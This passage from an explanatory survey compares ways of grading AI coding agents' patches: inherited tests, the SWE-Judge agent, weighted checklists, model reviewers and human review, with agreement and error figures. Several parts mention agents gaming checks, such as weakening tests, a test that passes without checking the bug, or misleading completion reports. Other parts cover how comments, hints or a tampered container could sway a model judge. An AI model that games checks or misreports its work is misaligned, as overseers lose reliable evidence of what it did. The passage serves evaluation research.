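A maintainer's rejection of a fix that the project once merged could reflect changed standards, missing context or personal taste. METR's data can't distinguish these causes, because only one maintainer reviewed each change. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, pytest's larger gap may reflect stricter project standards or just a stricter reviewer.

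Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, measured disagreement among reviewers at Google. Three of the researchers judged 52 changes meant to fix five bugs. Every change had passed a test that reproduced the bug. Each reviewer first listed the requirements for a valid fix. Their agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed about the cause of a bug, about whether unnecessary edits were acceptable, and about requirements unrelated to the program's behaviour.

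The lists caused much of the disagreement. When two reviewers used the same list, their kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. When one reviewer judged the same changes with two lists, the kappa between the two sets of verdicts was at most 0.49. The researchers then agreed on a standard format that includes the cause of the bug, the requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. Three new reviewers using lists in this format reached a kappa of 0.66.

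A shared list doesn't remove all disagreement. In a larger experiment with 115 changes, three reviewers using the same lists were unanimous on 81 (70%). Most of the disagreements came from overlooked requirements, unnecessary edits or unclear wording. Only two were about whether the code worked.

Human review is also slow. The annotators that Guan and colleagues hired for SWE-Cycle averaged one task an hour. At that rate, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to review the 11,041 accepted changes that SWE-ABS regraded automatically.

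### How SWE-Judge works

Guan and colleagues used those annotators to check a model that does the reviewing. Their benchmark, SWE-Cycle, has 489 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. In its hardest form, an agent gets only an issue and a bare repository, and has to set up the project, fix the bug and write tests for the fix. A fixed script can't easily grade such open-ended work. SWE-Judge, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, does it as follows:

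1. It checks whether the environment starts, whether the main packages load and whether the test program can find the tests. If the environment doesn't start, every later score that depends on running code is zero.
2. It runs the agent's tests on the code without the fix and then with it. They should fail because of the bug the first time and pass the second.
3. If the agent's tests are poor, it improves them with the help of the developers' tests.
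4. It works out from the issue and the reference fix what the change has to achieve, then reads the agent's code with those requirements in mind.
5. It runs the resulting tests and reads the log itself, without a parser.

SWE-Judge gives separate marks for reading and running. When the task is only to fix the bug, it marks the change like this:

| Mark | From reading the code | From running the tests |
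|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty, irrelevant or fundamentally wrong | the tests can't run, or a fail-to-pass test fails |
| 1 | on the right lines, but incomplete or too broad | the fail-to-pass tests pass, but existing behaviour breaks |
| 2 | correct, complete and reasonable in scope | all the tests pass |

A task counts as solved only if the code gets full marks both when it is run and when it is read. In the full version of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 90% of the marks given for running its code but only 61% of those given for reading it.

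SWE-Judge can also do things that a script can't, such as writing its own checking scripts, which it did in 35% of the full evaluations. In one task, an agent had to make NodeBB, a forum program, delete users' old profile pictures from the disk. The agent's tests didn't cover deleted accounts, so SWE-Judge wrote a test that created some pictures, deleted the account and checked the disk, where three pictures remained.

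### When SWE-Judge overruled the tests

SWE-Judge overruled test scripts in both directions. In several tasks involving Apache Lucene, a search library, the agent had set up the project correctly and all 108 tests passed, but the script gave it zero because its parser was written for Maven output and the project used Gradle. In a task from Teleport, which manages access to servers, the reference fix wrote certain names directly into several files, while the agent stored them in shared constants. All 13 fail-to-pass tests passed, but the script rejected the change because it required edits to particular files. SWE-Judge gave the change full marks.

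The script also made the opposite error and accepted faulty work. One agent fixed Django's handling of named tuples but applied the same change to ordinary lists and tuples, which broke them. The script accepted the change because it looked only at the target tests. SWE-Judge ran the complete suite and found five failures. In an Ansible task that required the agent to write a test, the agent's test imported a function that exists only after the fix. The test therefore failed on the old code and passed on the new code, as the script required, without checking for the bug.

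A better script could have handled some of these cases. One that read Gradle's output would have accepted the Lucene environments, and one that ran the whole suite would have rejected the Django change. Recognising that the Ansible test failed for the wrong reason takes more judgement.

Human annotators confirmed 95.6% of SWE-Judge's verdicts on a sample of 113 code changes. SWE-Judge and the script disagreed on most of the sample. In 93 such cases, the annotators sided with SWE-Judge 88 times and with the script twice, and thought both were wrong in the other three.

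These figures are probably too favourable. The people who settled the disputes could see SWE-Judge's marks and reasoning, as well as another model's analysis of the disagreement, which may have swayed them. On the full tasks, where annotators gave six marks each, 99.1% of their marks matched SWE-Judge's exactly. The Google reviewers agreed with one another far less, even with a shared list of requirements.

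### Marking against a checklist

SWE-Judge needs to run code for half of its marks. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't run the changed code, which makes it attractive for projects that nobody can get working. An agent first explores the repository and writes a checklist, or rubric, for the task. Each item has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). The items check whether the edits are limited to what the fix needs, whether they do what the issue asks, whether they avoid tricks such as weakening the tests, and whether the code can be expected to behave properly when it runs.

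A second model then reads the change and marks each item as met (1) or not met (0). If item i has weight wᵢ and mark sᵢ, the score is

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A checklist for `split_bill` might give these results for the four changes from the first section:

| Item | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the shares add up to the total for any amount | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| no two shares differ by more than one cent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
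| a split among 0 people still gives the error message | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the change edits only `split_bill` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.78** | **0.67** | **1.00** |

Change D gets full marks, although the developers' test rejected it. C gets the lowest score if the judge notices the missing cent. But B, which broke the error message, still scores 0.78, above the 0.7 that Raghavendra and colleagues treated as a pass in part of their analysis. An average can hide a serious fault, so it is better for choosing among several changes than for deciding whether one is correct.

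The study mainly used the checklists to choose between candidate changes. A small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote 16 changes for each task in SWE-bench Verified, and each method picked one. A random choice passed the benchmark's tests for 39.6% of the tasks, and a perfect choice would have passed for 65.6%. Choosing with the checklists reached 54.2%, compared with 49.0% for choosing with tests that an agent had written. Writing a checklist cost about $0.25 per task, and marking a change cost less than a cent.

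Reading the repository helped the checklist writer a little. Without access, the score fell by 1.4 points for this model's changes and by 4.0 points for another model's. An item written from the issue alone might be that the change "touches the right code path", while an item written after reading the code can include the name of the class to edit.

That precision can also make an item too specific. The developers' own fixes scored only 0.82 on average with checklists from Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly because the items were too strict about where to make the edits. When a change passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed items to be useful objections, such as a missed edge case, and 46% to be redundant, too specific or otherwise unhelpful. All the tasks came from projects that run, so the study doesn't show how well the method works on those that don't.

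Shi and colleagues had people edit the checklists first. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a draft for each bug from the bug report and the reference fix, and two developers corrected it. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting requirements. Gemini then judged the 115 changes, of which the human reviewers had accepted 44 and rejected 71. The published rates imply the following numbers of errors:

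| What the judge received | Valid changes rejected (of 44) | Invalid changes accepted (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| the edited checklist | 3 | 22 |
| the unedited checklist | 15 | 19 |
| only the reference fix | 7 | 29 |

The editing removed most of the false fails but did not reduce false passes. Some draft checklists had accepted only fixes that resembled the developers' own, and ten of the edits corrected this. People have to edit each bug's checklist only once, and the judge can then apply it to any number of changes.

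### How accurate model reviewers are

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested newer models on harder cases. They chose 90 changes that agents had written for Django and that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using SWE-ABS's stronger tests and their own corrections. The models could read the repository and run their own tests, but they had no access to a reference fix, the grading tests or the internet. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

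| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Even the best reviewer accepted nearly half of the wrong changes. These had already passed one set of tests, so they were harder to detect than ordinary wrong changes. If a sixth of the changes that pass the tests are wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django, review by Opus at high effort would raise the share of accepted changes that are correct from 83% to 91%. Such review is a useful second filter and rejects few good changes, but it falls far short of establishing that a change is correct.

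Some of the apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. Another model judged whether the issue required what the failing test checked. It decided that the issue clearly did for only 6 of the 55 wrong changes, and that it didn't for 32. A reviewer who accepted one of those 32 may have read the issue correctly, as with the Matplotlib figure without a canvas. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses this kind of review, though the results aren't favorable to it.

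These results are hard to compare with SWE-Judge's much higher 95% because the two tests were so different. SWE-Judge had the reference fix and the developers' tests, and people confirmed its verdicts after reading its explanations. Shen and colleagues took most of their labels from test results and corrected 11 of the 90 after the reviews were finished. Their reviewers had to find the faults unaided.

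Accuracy also depends on the question. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a model agreed with human annotators on 85% of decisions about whether a program broke an explicit requirement. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports strong agreement between models and people on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had damaged its environment. The models struggled to decide whether an agent had followed all its instructions, which required tracking everything it did over a long log.

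### What can mislead a model reviewer

A judge that sees the reference fix may prefer changes that resemble it. Guan and colleagues tested for this by hiding the fix from SWE-Judge. Its marks for code on the full tasks then rose by 18 points, mainly because it gave too much credit to partial fixes. When it could see the fix, it wrongly rejected at most 0.3% of the code changes, and they concluded that seeing the fix doesn't make the judge unfair to alternatives.

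That conclusion doesn't follow, because the evaluation counted a rejection as wrong only if the test script had accepted the change. If the script and SWE-Judge both rejected a good alternative for being unlike the reference fix, the rejection would count as correct. The marking instructions for the full tasks even reserve the top mark for code that is "highly aligned with gold direction", meaning the direction of the reference fix.

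Irrelevant hints in the instructions can also bias a model's judgement. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two pieces of code and added hints such as an appeal to authority or a suggestion that one version was a refinement. The hints raised accuracy when they favoured the right answer and lowered it, sometimes drastically, when they favoured the wrong one. A distraction in the instructions reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing tests from 77% to 63%.

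An agent's report that its change is complete and fully tested could have a similar effect, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test such reports. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore showed the judge only the task, the checklist and the final change, and Shen and colleagues removed the agent's messages. Both precautions leave in any comments the agent wrote in the code. Deliberate deception is even harder to guard against. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which a model judge detected harmful security patches with an average accuracy of only 55.4%. SWE-Judge also runs in the same container the agent used, so a tampered environment could affect its results.

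The agent and the judge may miss the same errors, particularly if they are the same model, as in SetupX. Guan and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The agents' solve rates differed by less than three points between the two judges, and Opus didn't favour the Claude agent. This makes favouritism unlikely, but both judges could still have missed the same errors. In the Django experiment, all three Claude models accepted two wrong changes from outside the main sample at every effort setting, 18 reviews in all.

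Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to decide whether parts of a change were necessary, and the two models agreed on 72 of 80 parts. The researchers still plan to have people check the labels.

Remembering the official fix can also mislead a model that reviews code. Given only the issue text, Opus 5.5 could reproduce every new line of the official fix for 38 of 67 Django issues. When it seemed to have judged a change from memory of the fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in its other reviews. It may have recognised the general approach and overlooked the flaw, or those changes may have been harder to judge.

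Finally, a judge's verdict can change from one run to the next, though the variation was small in these studies. Raghavendra and colleagues marked 100 checklist items five times each, and only two got different marks. Opus 5.5 repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews without changing a verdict, but with so few repeats the true rate of change could be as high as 16%. Short, specific questions probably help keep verdicts consistent. An evaluator can also cheaply run a model judge several times, though this won't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

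### Choosing a check

These methods make different mistakes, so combining them can help. Raghavendra and colleagues got better results by combining checklist scores with agent-written tests than by using either alone. A practical order is to run the quick executable checks first, have a model review whatever passes, and have people review only the disputed cases and a random sample of the rest, including changes that failed.

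| Check | What it requires | Typical error | Cost | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inherited tests | a working environment and the developers' tests | false passes from weak tests, false fails from overspecified ones | low once the environment works | moderate if the tests are hidden and run in a fresh copy; a copied fix still passes |
| strengthened tests | a working environment, existing tests and a reference fix | false fails where new tests copy the reference fix | about $2.50 per task for SWE-ABS, plus checking by hand | better against incomplete fixes; a copied fix still passes |
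| purpose-written tests | a working environment and an expert who understands the project | false passes where nobody thought to test | high for each task, low for each change | good while the solutions and tests stay private |
| static checks | the code and usually its libraries | false passes for faults that appear only when the program runs | very low | poor; an empty stand-in for a library can satisfy a search for missing imports |
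| proofs | a formal specification, and code that a proof checker can handle | a specification that doesn't match what users want | high to write, low to check | very good if the agent can't alter the specification |
| model review | the request and the change, preferably with the repository and a checklist | false passes for subtle faults | about 1 to 12 cents per change at high effort in the Django experiment | uncertain; comments and reports may sway the judge |
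| human review | people who know the project, preferably with shared requirements | inconsistent verdicts on quality and unnecessary edits | high; about an hour per task for SWE-Cycle's annotators | probably good against obvious tricks, but little measured |
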